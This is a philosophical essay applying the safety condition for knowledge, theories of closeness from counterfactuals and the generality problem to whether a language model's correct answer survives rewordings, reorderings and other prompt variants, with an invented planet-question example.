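# Which changes to a prompt count as close possible worlds for a language model

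## The safety condition, and how it applies to a prompt

Some epistemologists hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. This requirement is called the safety condition. Its defenders explain "could not easily" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, ranked by their similarity to the actual world. A believer meets the condition when she is not in error in the closest worlds. The best-known defenders are Ernest Sosa, who later gave the condition up, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. They disagree about whether it allows any error.

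A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write replies to written inputs, called prompts. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, or change its choice when the options of a multiple-choice question are reordered. We can therefore ask whether a model's correct answer could easily have been wrong, just as we can with a person's. The answer depends on which other prompts we count as close to the one the user sent. What follows assumes that a model's answer counts as a belief.

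### Why a true belief may fall short

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. The clock had stopped exactly twelve hours before. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she does not know the time, because she is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier made the point famous in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells one of his cases. Jones hears from his boss that Smith will get a promotion, sees Smith put ten coins in his pocket, and infers that the man who will get the promotion has ten coins in his pocket. Jones gets the promotion instead, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket.

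Not all luck prevents knowledge. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's DNA at a crime scene by chance and can still gain knowledge from it. A lottery winner can also know that she has won. Luck prevents knowledge only when, given how a person formed her belief, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true. This is what happens with the stopped clock. A safety theorist can point to a close world in which the person walked past a few minutes earlier and the clock led her to believe falsely that it was noon.

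Robert Nozick had earlier proposed the sensitivity condition, which requires that the person not hold the belief in the nearest world where it is false. This condition excludes some beliefs that ordinarily count as knowledge. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) takes an example from Sosa, in which Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a reliable, well-serviced chute and believes a few moments later that it has reached the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way, so his belief is not sensitive. But a snag could not easily have happened in such a chute, so his belief is safe, which matches the ordinary judgement that he knows.

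### Error in no close case, or in only a few

Under Sosa's formula, a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, traces how Sosa then tied the formula to the basis of the belief, the method or grounds on which the person formed it. One of Sosa's examples, which Collin borrows, shows why the basis matters. A hypochondriac takes a hard blow and correctly believes that he is in pain. He would have believed the same after a very slight blow, so there are many close worlds in which he is wrong. Holding the basis fixed excludes those worlds, because he actually formed his belief in response to a hard blow, and hard blows do hurt him.

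Williamson allows no error in close cases. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, state this strict version as the condition that a person knows something only if there is no close possible world in which she falsely believes it. They call the close worlds the "safety set of worlds". Williamson defends the strictness by appealing to how people talk about ordinary danger, in an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A person who was shot was not safe from bullets, and a person who is safe from X's bullets, Y's and everybody else's is safe from bullets. Both inferences hold if "safe" means "at no risk", but they fail if it means "at small risk", because improbable things happen and many small risks can add up to a large one. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, therefore treats safety as modal in structure, not as a matter of probability.

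Pritchard thinks that banning error in every nearby world would conflict with much of what people ordinarily count as knowledge. In 2005 he required truth in "nearly all (if not all)" nearby worlds (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Epistemic Luck*). But a flat "nearly all" has trouble with lotteries. Lottie holds a ticket with odds of a million to one against it and concludes from the odds alone that it has lost. Luttie also holds a ticket, but she reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Both are right, but intuitively only Luttie knows, although a misprint is likelier than a win. Pritchard explains the difference by distance. For Lottie to be wrong, a few coloured balls have to fall in a slightly different arrangement. For Luttie to be wrong, somebody at the newspaper has to enter the wrong numbers and several careful copy-editors have to miss the mistake.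 So he allows no error in the very closest worlds and more error as worlds get further away, without giving a percentage. A single cut-off such as 90% of cases is easy to compute, but it treats errors in the closest worlds the same as errors in more distant ones.

Philosophers still dispute whether knowledge requires safety in any of these versions. In Sosa's own counterexample, a jokester controls both a surface and the light that falls on it. A person sees a red surface in white light and believes it is red. The jokester might as easily have shown her a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same, yet Sosa came to think that she plausibly knows the surface is red. Pritchard resists a similar case, in which a woman drinks pure water that a bystander very nearly spiked with a tasteless toxin. He says she does not know that her water is pure, since she could so easily have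 been drinking the toxin. On Comesaña's reading, Sosa kept the idea of safety but made it part of the notion of a competence, a stable disposition that would not easily produce a false belief under suitably normal conditions. Someone still has to say which conditions are normal, and Sosa seems ready to grant that nobody can do so without already relying on judgements about knowledge.

### The condition stated for a prompt

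Take a model M, a question q, and the prompt x that put q to the model. Write M(x) for the answer that M gives on x. Write N(x) for the set of close prompts, the prompts on which M must also avoid error for its answer to count as safe. N(x) contains x itself, just as the actual world is the closest world to itself. The strict version is then:

*M's answer to q on x is safe if and only if M gives no false answer to q on any prompt in N(x).*

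The tolerant version needs a threshold t, say 90%:

*M's answer to q on x is safe if and only if M(x) is true and at least a share t of the answers that M gives to q on prompts in N(x) are true.*

The tolerant version needs a separate requirement that M(x) be true, because otherwise M could be wrong on x and still pass by being right on enough of the other prompts in N(x). The strict version already requires M to be right on every prompt in N(x), including x.

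Both versions count false answers and ignore missing ones, as philosophers do with beliefs. A person who sees a car coming can know that it is coming even though, in some close world, she turned to look at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. Likewise, a model that declines to answer a close prompt, or replies that it does not know, has made no error there. An answer is identified by its content rather than its label. If B stands for Jupiter on one prompt and Saturn on the next, a model that replies B both times has given two different answers.

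The basis of the answer includes at least the model and its settings, so another model's mistakes are irrelevant. Whether it also includes the prompt's wording and layout depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced the answer.

Williamson's point about small risks carries over to prompts. Suppose a model correctly answers all ten questions in a prompt, and the prompt has ten close variants. On the first variant the model gets only the first question wrong, on the second only the second, and so on. Each answer is right on nine of the ten variants and so passes a 90% threshold, but the list of ten answers contains a mistake on every variant. Under the strict version, if each answer is safe over the same set of close prompts, so is the whole list.

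### Why a different answer can count against the one given

The definitions cover any false answer to q, whereas Sosa's formula concerns only the belief that the person actually holds. The wider wording is needed because of necessary truths, which are true in every possible world. Pritchard imagines someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe in arithmetic and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief is true in every world, so it passes any test that checks only whether the same belief is false in close worlds, whatever method produced it. Yet the coin could easily have landed the other way and led her to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Pritchard therefore asks whether the person forms a false belief on the same basis in a close world, even about a different proposition. Collin cites Brian Weatherson's names for the two tests, "content-safety" for the narrow one and "belief-safety"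 for the wide one.

Settled facts about nature raise the same problem, even though they are not logically necessary. Collin gives the example of a man who takes a hallucinogen and comes to believe that moving objects contract. This is true in our world and in all nearby worlds, so his belief also passes the narrow test.

When only the prompt varies, a correct answer to a question with a fixed answer is automatically content-safe. Rewording a question about which planet spins fastest does not change how fast the planets spin, so if a model correctly answers "Jupiter" on x, then "Jupiter" is a true answer to q on every prompt in N(x). This holds even if the model answers "Saturn" on every other prompt in the set. The safety condition distinguishes such a model from a dependable one only if "Saturn" on a close prompt counts against "Jupiter" on the actual one.

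We must also choose which false beliefs count against safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies one of Williamson's formulations to Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is on them. The first card makes her believe that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. On this formulation, the false belief is enough to deprive her of knowledge about oranges. If the method were "running the model", a single wrong answer to any question would likewise prevent every right answer the model gives from counting as knowledge. Another of Williamson's formulations counts only false beliefs in propositions close to the original, formed on a close basis. Counting every answer to q, but no answers to other questions, is a similar restriction.

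The wider test still lets some lucky beliefs through. Collin's Gullible Joe believes whatever he is told by a magic 8-ball that happens to state only necessary truths. He never goes wrong, in this world or in any close one, but he still does not know what he believes. Similarly, a model that replied "Jupiter" to every question about planets would be safe on the question about the shortest day, even though it would get the question about the smallest planet wrong. Pritchard concedes that safety alone is not enough for knowledge and adds that the success must owe something to the believer's own abilities. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that this addition does not solve the problem with necessary truths. On the views of Williamson and Pritchard, safety is still necessary for knowledge.

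### Close cases that a tester can run

Philosophers have to imagine what happens in close worlds, since nobody can send Russell's observer back to look at the clock at ten to twelve. With a language model, a tester can enter the changed prompt and read the output. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls this the "simple semantics" of counterfactuals. Somebody who asked a model for its favourite colour can find out what it would have replied to a question about its favourite food by asking it that question now.

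Researchers agree that this is correct when the model behaves deterministically. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 0, the model is at least approximately a function Y = f(X) from prompts to outputs, so the output it would have produced on another prompt is the value of f for that prompt.

The disagreement concerns positive temperatures, at which the model draws each successive token, a small unit of text, from a probability distribution. Two other groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, use a more complicated method for that case. It models the randomness of the actual run separately and uses what that run reveals about it to work out the counterfactual output, which biases the result towards the output that the model actually gave. It also requires access to the sampling process, which the makers of most commercial models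 do not provide. Beckers argues that the simple method is right here too. Given that the model produced y on x, the probability that it would have produced y′ on a different prompt x′ is its ordinary probability of producing y′ on x′:

P′(y′ | x, y, x′) = P(y′ | x′)

His proof relies on the fact that every token these models generate depends on the whole prompt. The actual run therefore carries no information about which tokens would have been drawn if the prompt had been different. The result holds if we treat sampling as truly random, although computers imitate randomness deterministically.

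From here on, the model's output is deterministic, so one run per prompt shows what M answers. With random sampling, a second run on the same prompt might give a wrong answer, and a set of other prompts would miss that possibility. Whether a given prompt belongs in N(x) depends on what "close" should mean, which philosophers dispute, so more runs can't settle it.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a model whether Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. The tester then writes 20 variants of the prompt and runs the model once on each.

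Six of them are rewordings, which ask the same question in other words, and the model gets all six right. Four are formatting changes, which alter only the layout, and it gets all four right. Six are option reorderings, and it gets five right but answers Saturn when Saturn is listed first. Four add irrelevant context, a sentence that gives no evidence about the answer, such as a remark that the tester's cousin has just bought a telescope. The model gets only two of these right.

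| Set of close prompts | Right answers | Safe if every case must be right? | Safe if at least 90% must be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings and formatting changes | 10 of 10 (100%) | Yes | Yes |
| Rewordings, formatting changes and option reorderings | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | No | Yes |
| All 20 variants | 17 of 20 (85%) | No | No |

The counts leave out the original prompt, which belongs to every set. Including it makes them 11 of 11, 16 of 17 and 18 of 21, and changes no verdict.

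The model and its 21 answers are the same in every row, so only the choice of set changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The strict and tolerant versions give different verdicts only in the middle row. A graded version of the kind that Pritchard favours gives another result. His 2007 formulation, which Collin quotes, requires truth in all very close worlds and in most nearby ones. Suppose that rewordings and formatting changes are the very close prompts and that the other ten variants are nearby. The model makes no mistake on the very close prompts and is right on 17 of the 20 variants overall, so the answer is safe even when all 20 are counted. If option reorderings also count as very close, the one reply of Saturn makes the answer unsafe.

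The result under the tolerant version also depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester writes. Ten more rewordings, all answered correctly, would bring the total to 27 of 30, or 90%, and the answer would pass despite the same three mistakes. Anyone who uses a percentage therefore has to decide how to weight each prompt, for instance by how often users send prompts like it. The strict version needs no weights, and adding prompts cannot make a failed answer pass. A strict theorist who thinks that this model knows which planet has the shortest day has to argue that the option reordering and the two irrelevant sentences that led to the mistakes did not produce prompts close to the original.

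## What makes one prompt close to another: the philosophical arguments

To exclude the reordered options or the remark about a telescope from the set of close prompts, we need an account of what makes one case close to another. Philosophers developed such accounts to explain counterfactuals, sentences about what would have happened if things had been different. The best-known account is in Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. On his analysis, "if it were that A, it would be that C" is true when some world in which A and C both hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world in which A holds and C does not.

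Overall similarity depends on many particular similarities and differences, and the formula does not fix how much each one counts. Lewis regards this as a virtue, because the right weights differ with the context. Speakers can properly say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, though not both at once. Some similarities have no weight at all, such as a similar ratio of vowels to consonants when someone asks how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's.

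First impressions of similarity can also mislead. Kit Fine objected that the analysis makes a plainly true sentence false: "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." A world in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis replies by comparing candidate worlds, assuming that our laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works. He counts as closest a world in which a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, slightly violating our laws, and the missiles launch. A world with no violation of our laws would have to differ from ours throughout its past. If a second small violation stopped the signal, Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button and the click would still be on the tape. Removing every trace would take a vast and varied set of violations.

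Since the sentence about Nixon is true, the world in which the missiles fly must be the closest. Lewis works out which priorities would produce that result. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature comes first, then maximising the region in which the facts match the actual world exactly, then avoiding small breaches. Approximate similarity in the facts has little or no importance, "even in matters that concern us greatly". Lewis reasons from judgements about counterfactuals to the ordering, rather than starting with a notion of similarity.

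### Rival readings of "close"

Philosophers disagree about whether the safety condition can use this ordering unchanged. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, thinks that Pritchard's "nearby" worlds are the worlds of Lewis's theory. He tests a belief by asking whether the person would believe truly if she formed a belief in that way, and he lets the answer determine which worlds are near. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawthorne disagrees because counterfactuals hold the past fixed and safety does not. For example, Sally walks into a showroom where red shoes stand under red lights. She does not know that the shoes are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones. Safety must then count the world with white shoes as close, even though it differs from ours before Sally arrives, so safety seems to need its own weights.

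A safety theorist also has to say which worlds are too far away to matter, because an error counts only if it occurs in a close enough world. Lewis's formula needs no such boundary because it only compares worlds with one another.

Pritchard understands closeness as resemblance between whole worlds. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* recounts a talk in which Hawthorne objected to this. Pritchard says that no very similar world contains a snag in Ernie's rubbish chute that would stop his bag. But tiny physical changes can have strange large-scale effects, so there may be worlds that differ from ours by almost nothing and in which the bag never arrives. If those worlds count as close, hardly any belief about the future is safe. The same worry applies to prompts if a single extra character can change a model's answer.

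Other philosophers say that a case is close if it could easily have happened. Hawthorne considered two ways of making this more precise. The first counts any outcome with some objective chance as close. Beliefs about the past then count as safe too readily, because the past has a chance of one, and beliefs about the future count as unsafe, because almost any disaster has some chance. The second uses the ordinary notion of danger, which avoids the physics but has other odd results. Suppose a man optimistically believes that the lion in front of him will not attack, and he is right only because someone has glued it to the ground. He is in no danger of error, yet he does not know. This example shows only that a safe belief can fall short of knowledge, which Pritchard already accepts. The first proposal's problem with small everyday risks is more serious, because it threatens beliefs that we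 do count as knowledge.

Williamson declines to define closeness independently of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that anyone who applied a general understanding of safety "without reference to knowing itself" would very likely get the wrong result. On his view, we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can say whether a case of error was close enough to matter.

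Hawthorne also described choices about the form of the closeness relation. Closeness is usually symmetric, so if A is close to B, then B is close to A. But most non-sceptics want to say that an ordinary person knows she is not a brain in a vat, while a brain in a vat does not know that it lacks a body. Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow replace closeness with a ranking by normality, which can hold in one direction only. Someone in the normal case can then rule out a strange case, even though someone in the strange case cannot rule out the normal one.

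Under any of these readings, most safety theorists count only errors made on the same basis. Goldstein and Hawthorne trace this restriction to Nozick in *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods*. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, a shorter account of Hawthorne's talk, concludes that no notion of closeness is neutral and that each choice produces a substantially different theory.

### Baumann's and Bogardus's objections

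Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, argues that knowledge does not require safety, and that nobody has a non-arbitrary way of saying which worlds are close. In his example, two rival bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other. Frank sees a robber leave the bank and takes him for Nogood. Then the mask slips, as it never does on any other day, and Frank sees that the robber is Gottit. Frank clearly knows this. But Nogood could easily have robbed the bank in his Gottit mask, and Frank would then have falsely believed that the robber was Gottit.

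A safety theorist can reply that the cases with Nogood in his mask are not close to the actual one. Baumann asks what would make them distant. If Frank's reasons consist of how things look to him, they are much the same in both cases, since the masked Nogood looks exactly like Gottit. If his reasons include facts he cannot detect, such as whose face it really is, then the masked cases are distant only because the belief is false in them, and every true belief would be safe. Requiring the same method in close cases leads to the same dilemma.

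Baumann adds a second story, in which every robber except Gottit wears a Gottit mask and Gottit has forgotten his own. Frank sees Gottit's real face but doesn't know it is Gottit, because he could easily have seen an impostor. So the cases in which Frank sees a masked impostor are close in this story, and Baumann can't see why a slipping mask would make them distant in the first story.

But the slip seems to matter. Frank sees one face come away and another appear, which he would not see if Nogood were wearing his mask. A safety theorist can include what Frank sees in the basis of his belief, just as Sosa included the hardness of the blow in the basis of the hypochondriac's belief. Baumann grants that Frank may have a better reason when the mask slips, but denies that this small difference makes the other cases remote. That reply is weak against a theorist who holds the basis fixed, because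 she can ignore the masked cases even if they are close.

Baumann's more general complaint is harder to answer. Two people can disagree about which worlds are close without either being mistaken, but nobody can reasonably deny that Frank knows. If knowledge required safety, Baumann argues, we would not expect a clear verdict about knowledge and an unclear one about safety. Williamson can answer that the clear verdict about knowledge settles which worlds are close. Baumann replies that explaining knowledge by safety, safety by closeness and closeness by knowledge tells us little, though it is not viciously circular.

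Bogardus agrees with Baumann's conclusion but not with his example. He thinks several well-known counterexamples confuse danger at the time of the belief with danger just before it. Suppose poisonous gas is drifting into your house and you find your gas mask at the last second. You were in danger, but now you can breathe safely. Likewise, by the time the person in these counterexamples forms her belief, the threat of error has passed, so the belief is safe.

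In Bogardus's own example, the threat is still present when Smith forms her belief. The world's most accurate clock hangs in her office. Against all odds, someone has left a radioactive isotope near it, which will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, while the clock is still working, and forms a true belief about the time. Bogardus judges that she knows the time, although she could very easily have arrived a minute later and read 8:22 from a frozen clock.

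Williamson could reply that reading a working clock and reading a frozen one are different bases for belief, so the frozen clock doesn't threaten Smith's knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats drinking pure water and drinking undetectably poisoned water as different bases for believing that one's water is pure. Russell's observer still doesn't know the time, because the clock she actually read had stopped. But on this view a basis depends on facts that the believer can't detect, and a theorist who chooses those facts freely can make almost any true belief safe.

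### Four rules for prompts

These readings suggest four rules for deciding which prompts are close to the one that a user sent.

- **Text rule:** a prompt is closer the fewer characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into it.
- **Meaning rule:** a prompt is closer the more nearly it means the same as the original.
- **Evidence rule:** a prompt is close if it asks the same question and gives the model the same evidence about the answer.
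- **Asking rule:** a prompt is closer the more easily the user could have sent it instead.

The text and meaning rules judge closeness by resemblance, the evidence rule is similar to Baumann's test of whether the reasons are the same, and the asking rule judges closeness by what could easily have happened. Williamson's view gives no rule, because it implies that we cannot settle which prompts are close before we judge whether the model knows.

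Suppose a pupil who speaks only English types this homework question: "Which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn?" The table ranks six variants from 1 (closest) to 6, with an equals sign for ties. The rewording is "Which turns once on its axis in the least time: Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn?", which shares no content words with the original except the planets' names. The last variant adds a meaningless string of 20 characters after the question, which a program found by searching for one that would make the model answer wrongly.

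| Variant | Text rule | Meaning rule | Evidence rule | Asking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra space | 1 | 1= | 1= | 1 |
| "Longest" instead of "shortest" | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Rewording with no shared content words | 4= | 4 | 1= | 2 |
| French translation | 4= | 1= | 1= | 5 |
| The question after three pages of unrelated email | 6 | 5 | 1= | 4 |
| The question followed by the meaningless string | 3 | 1= | 1= | 6 |

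Under the text rule, the extra space counts as one change and "longest" counts as four. The string counts as about 20 changes, the rewording and the translation as roughly 30 each, and the emails as several thousand.

Under the meaning rule, the space, the translation and the meaningless string are the closest changes, because none of them alters what the question means. The rewording is slightly further away, because a planet's day can also mean the time from one noon to the next. Jupiter is the right answer on both readings, but they would give different answers if the question were whether Mercury or Venus has the longer day, because Venus takes longer to rotate but Mercury has a longer time between noons. The emails keep the question intact but add a lot of other content.

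The evidence rule ranks five variants as equally close, because nothing in the emails or the string is evidence about how fast the planets turn. The rule has to mention the question as well as the evidence. Otherwise the prompt with "longest" would also count as close, since it too contains no evidence about how long the planets' days are.

Under the asking rule, how closely each change ranks depends on the pupil. She might press the space bar twice, phrase the question differently, go on to ask about the longest day, or leave pasted email text above her question. She would not write in French or type the string. For a bilingual pupil in Brussels, the French translation would be much closer.

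### Where the rules conflict

The prompt with "longest" ranks second under the text rule but last under the meaning and evidence rules. The string ties with an extra space under the meaning and evidence rules but ranks last under the asking rule. We could try to settle such conflicts by combining the rankings into one.

Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that a result from voting theory limits how different respects of similarity can be combined into one ranking of worlds by closeness. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Kroedel and Huber treat the respects of similarity as the voters and the worlds as the candidates.

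The table contains an example in which going by the majority of rules does not rank the variants by closeness to the original. Under two of the three text, meaning and asking rules, "longest" is closer than the string. The string is also closer than the rewording under two of the three, and so is the rewording compared with "longest". Adding the evidence rule still gives no ranking, because the string then beats the rewording and the rewording beats "longest", but "longest" and the string are tied.

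Lewis's priorities suggest another approach, in which the most important respect decides and the others only break ties. This always gives a ranking, but it violates Arrow's condition that no single voter (here, a respect of similarity) always decides the outcome. That may be acceptable for prompts if we can say why one respect matters more than the others. To look for a reason, we can follow Lewis's method and start from verdicts that seem clearly right or wrong.

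The text rule gives the least plausible results. It counts the prompt with "longest" as closer to the original than any rewording, although the correct answer to that prompt is Mars. A tester who marked the replies automatically against the original answer would count "Mars" as a mistake. If she marks them properly, the prompt makes no difference to whether "Jupiter" was safe, because it is a different question. It matters only if we follow Williamson's wider formulation and also count false answers to closely related questions. One reason to count them is that a model that wrongly names Saturn as the planet with the longest day may have guessed about the shortest. But the two questions are then close because of their subject matter, and the number of letters they share is irrelevant.

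The evidence rule wrongly treats the question followed by any string of 20 characters as being as close as the question with an extra space. An English keyboard has 95 printing characters, counting the space, so there are 95²⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁹, such strings, nearly all of them meaningless. Under the strict version of safety, the model's answer is unsafe if even one of these strings makes it answer "Saturn", however well it does on everything that people actually write. Under the tolerant version, the meaningless strings so outnumber everything else that the score measures only how the model responds to them, and a model could fail every ordinary rewording and still pass. The meaning rule has the same problem.

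The asking rule excludes the string. It also makes closeness asymmetric, as Goodman and Salow want. The pupil could not easily have sent the string, but someone who did send it could easily have left it out. So a failure on the plain question counts against the answer to the prompt with the string, but not vice versa.

Its weakness is that the verdict depends on who is asking. That is not absurd in itself, since many philosophers accept that a person who sees a real barn knows that it is a barn in ordinary countryside, but not in a district full of barn façades. But suppose an app has a single button that always sends the planet question in the same words. The pupil could not have sent anything else, so the set of close prompts contains only the original, and a lucky correct answer counts as safe. To avoid this result, we would have to ask what users in general could easily send, and then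 specify which users we mean.

On these verdicts, closeness should depend first on whether a prompt asks the same question, second on whether it adds evidence, and third on how easily someone could have sent it. The number of shared letters should not matter. This order excludes the prompt with "longest" and puts the one with the string last among the others, but it does not settle whether the prompt with three pages of email should count as close.

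### Whether another prompt is another episode

All four rules assume that a different prompt can be a close case of the same event. Someone might object that a different prompt is a new input, so the model's reply to it belongs to a different episode from the one in which it answered "Jupiter".

The philosophers' own examples count against this objection. When Jones looks at the one real barn among the façades, we worry that he could easily have looked at a different structure from another point on the road. That case counts as close even though he would have seen something else. If Jones had looked at the real barn from another angle and mistaken it for a silo, we would also begin to doubt that he had known it was a barn. Rewording the planet question is like changing the angle, since the model is still answering the same question.

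Some changes of view are too large to count as close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who looks at a pencil and then walks backwards until it is a blur. The mistakes he makes from a distance do not show that he didn't know there was a pencil when he stood beside it. Williamson explains this by treating close and distant looks as different bases for belief. Putting three pages of email above a question might be more like moving farther away than like changing the angle, but we can't tell which from the comparison with the barn.

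Bogardus's point about timing makes the objection stronger. By the time the model answers, the user has sent her prompt, so any danger that she would word it differently has passed. A deterministic model could then give only one answer, so every correct answer would be safe. But Bogardus warns against any test that every true belief passes. He tells us to ask what the believer's method would produce, rather than what it did produce. Russell's observer had also already chosen when to look at the clock, yet Bogardus counts her belief as unsafe because reading a stopped clock could easily have misled her.

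Whether other wordings of the prompt are relevant depends on how we describe the model's method. They are relevant if the method is answering questions about planets, but not if it is answering this exact text. This is the generality problem, which reliabilists face whenever they have to say what kind of process produced a belief.

### Whether Williamson's view makes the test circular

Testing a model on close prompts seems pointless if we can't say which prompts are close without already knowing whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model says that Jupiter has the shortest day but fails when the answer options are reordered. A tester who thinks the model knows the answer can say the reordered prompt was not close, while one who thinks it was guessing can say it was. Bogardus points out that nobody could produce a counterexample to a condition that works like this, which is why he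 leaves Williamson out of his argument.

Williamson accepts the circularity and denies that it is a fault. He uses safety to describe how knowledge is structured, as a scientist uses a simplified model, and not to find out whether someone knows. Some consequences hold however we understand closeness. For example, every case is close to itself, so a false belief is never knowledge. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne thinks that treating safety as a model makes counterexamples less damaging, since we expect a model to simplify, but also limits what safety can explain. If a philosopher decides that the possibility that she is a brain in a vat is remote because she judges that she knows she has hands, she has not explained why it is remote.

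This reply is harder to defend for language models than for people. Almost everyone agrees that Frank knows who robbed the bank, so a philosopher can use that judgement to decide which cases are close. There is no such agreement about what a language model knows, or whether it knows anything, and the test is usually run to settle that.

On Williamson's view, a tester can still measure how a model responds to changes in a prompt. Whether the model answers "Saturn" when Saturn is listed first doesn't depend on anyone's view about knowledge. The tester can establish that a model made no mistakes on 200 rewordings and 14 on 200 reorderings, and can conclude that its answers are unsafe if reorderings are close. But she can't measure whether reorderings are close. If she reports each kind of change separately, readers who accept different rules for closeness can draw different conclusions from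 the same results.

She also has to choose the set before she sees the results. Suppose the model answers "Saturn" on one reordering, and she then decides that this prompt was not close, only because the model got it wrong. Baumann objects to the same move when a theorist excludes the masked robbers because Frank would be mistaken about them. By that reasoning she could exclude every prompt on which the model fails, and any correct answer would count as safe.

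## The generality problem and the choice of prompts

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified, or is knowledge, when a reliable process produced it. A lucky guess falls short on this view because guessing usually leads to false beliefs. But the event that produced a particular belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, and each event belongs to many types with different success rates. The generality problem is how to specify which of these types determines whether the belief is justified or is knowledge.

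### Which process produced the belief

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who can tell common trees apart. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. She clearly knows this, so a reliabilist has to say that a reliable process produced her belief. But the process can be described in several ways. Smith formed the belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and by judging that a maple is near because something looks like one, which is more reliable still. She also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (a pane of glass), which people usually do badly. Reliabilists can't assess Smith's belief until they choose among these descriptions.

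The same choice arises when a model answers "Jupiter". In the invented example with 20 variants, the model was right on 18 of 21 prompts, counting the original. If we define the process as answering the question in any of these forms, its reliability is 86%. If we define it as answering the question when the prompt contains nothing else, we leave out the four prompts with irrelevant context, and its reliability is 16 of 17, or 94%. If we define it as answering this exact text, its reliability is 100%.

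A process type can be too narrow or too broad. A type with only one member is perfectly reliable if the belief it produces is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false, which philosophers call the single-case problem. Under a very broad type, such as answering questions, beliefs that plainly differ in quality get the same status, which philosophers call the no-distinction problem.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general rule, because otherwise anyone could pick a type case by case to fit the verdict they want. They compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then deciding what is suitable by looking at the winners. The rule must also give reasonable verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And it can't bring in some other standard of justification under the name of reliability, for instance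 by recognising only two types, belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence. Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

They also mention the separate task of fixing the range of evaluation, the cases over which we count a type's successes. For this they borrow William Alston's formula that a reliable type yields mostly truths over a wide range of the situations we typically encounter. Someone who tests a model on varied prompts must say both what process produced the answer and over which prompts to count its successes.

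### Evidence, algorithms and ordinary descriptions

For Juan Comesaña, the relevant type is forming the belief that p on the basis of evidence E. To apply this to a model, we have to say what its evidence is. If it is the whole text of the prompt, an extra space makes a new type. If it is only the information that bears on the answer, all 21 prompts supply the same evidence and belong to one type, as they do under the evidence rule for closeness.

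On either reading, the type includes the content of the belief, which brings back Pritchard's difficulty with propositions that are always true. Jonathan Matheson raised this objection to Comesaña. The belief that Jupiter has the shortest day counts as perfectly reliable on any evidence, even a coin toss. A later development of Comesaña's view requires reliability on several types at once, from the exact pair of content and evidence to more general pairs. Someone who relies on the coin fails this test, because she is often wrong about which planet has the shortest day. But the view still needs an account of how similar the more general pairs must be to the original one.

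James Beebe and Jack Lyons classify cases by how the believer processes information. Beebe counts two cases as the same type only if systems with the same cognitive architecture solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure. Lyons requires the same algorithm with the same parameter values. For him, a parameter is a factor that systematically affects how the believer processes information, not one that only affects how often she is right.

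These answers are harder to apply to a language model than they might seem. The model processes every prompt with the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output. Its architecture and sequence of calculations are also the same whether it is naming the capital of France or inventing a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The type of process therefore seems to be "running this model", which is so broad that both outputs count as equally reliable.

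We could avoid this by describing the procedure at a higher level. But a person uses the same brain to remember one fact and to work out another, and a model might use the same weights for both, so a tester would need evidence about what happens inside the model to decide whether a reworded question belongs to the same type. Lyons's parameters don't settle the matter either. Every change to a prompt changes some of the numbers the model computes. If any such change counts, each prompt has its own type, and if only systematic changes count, someone has to say which changes are systematic.

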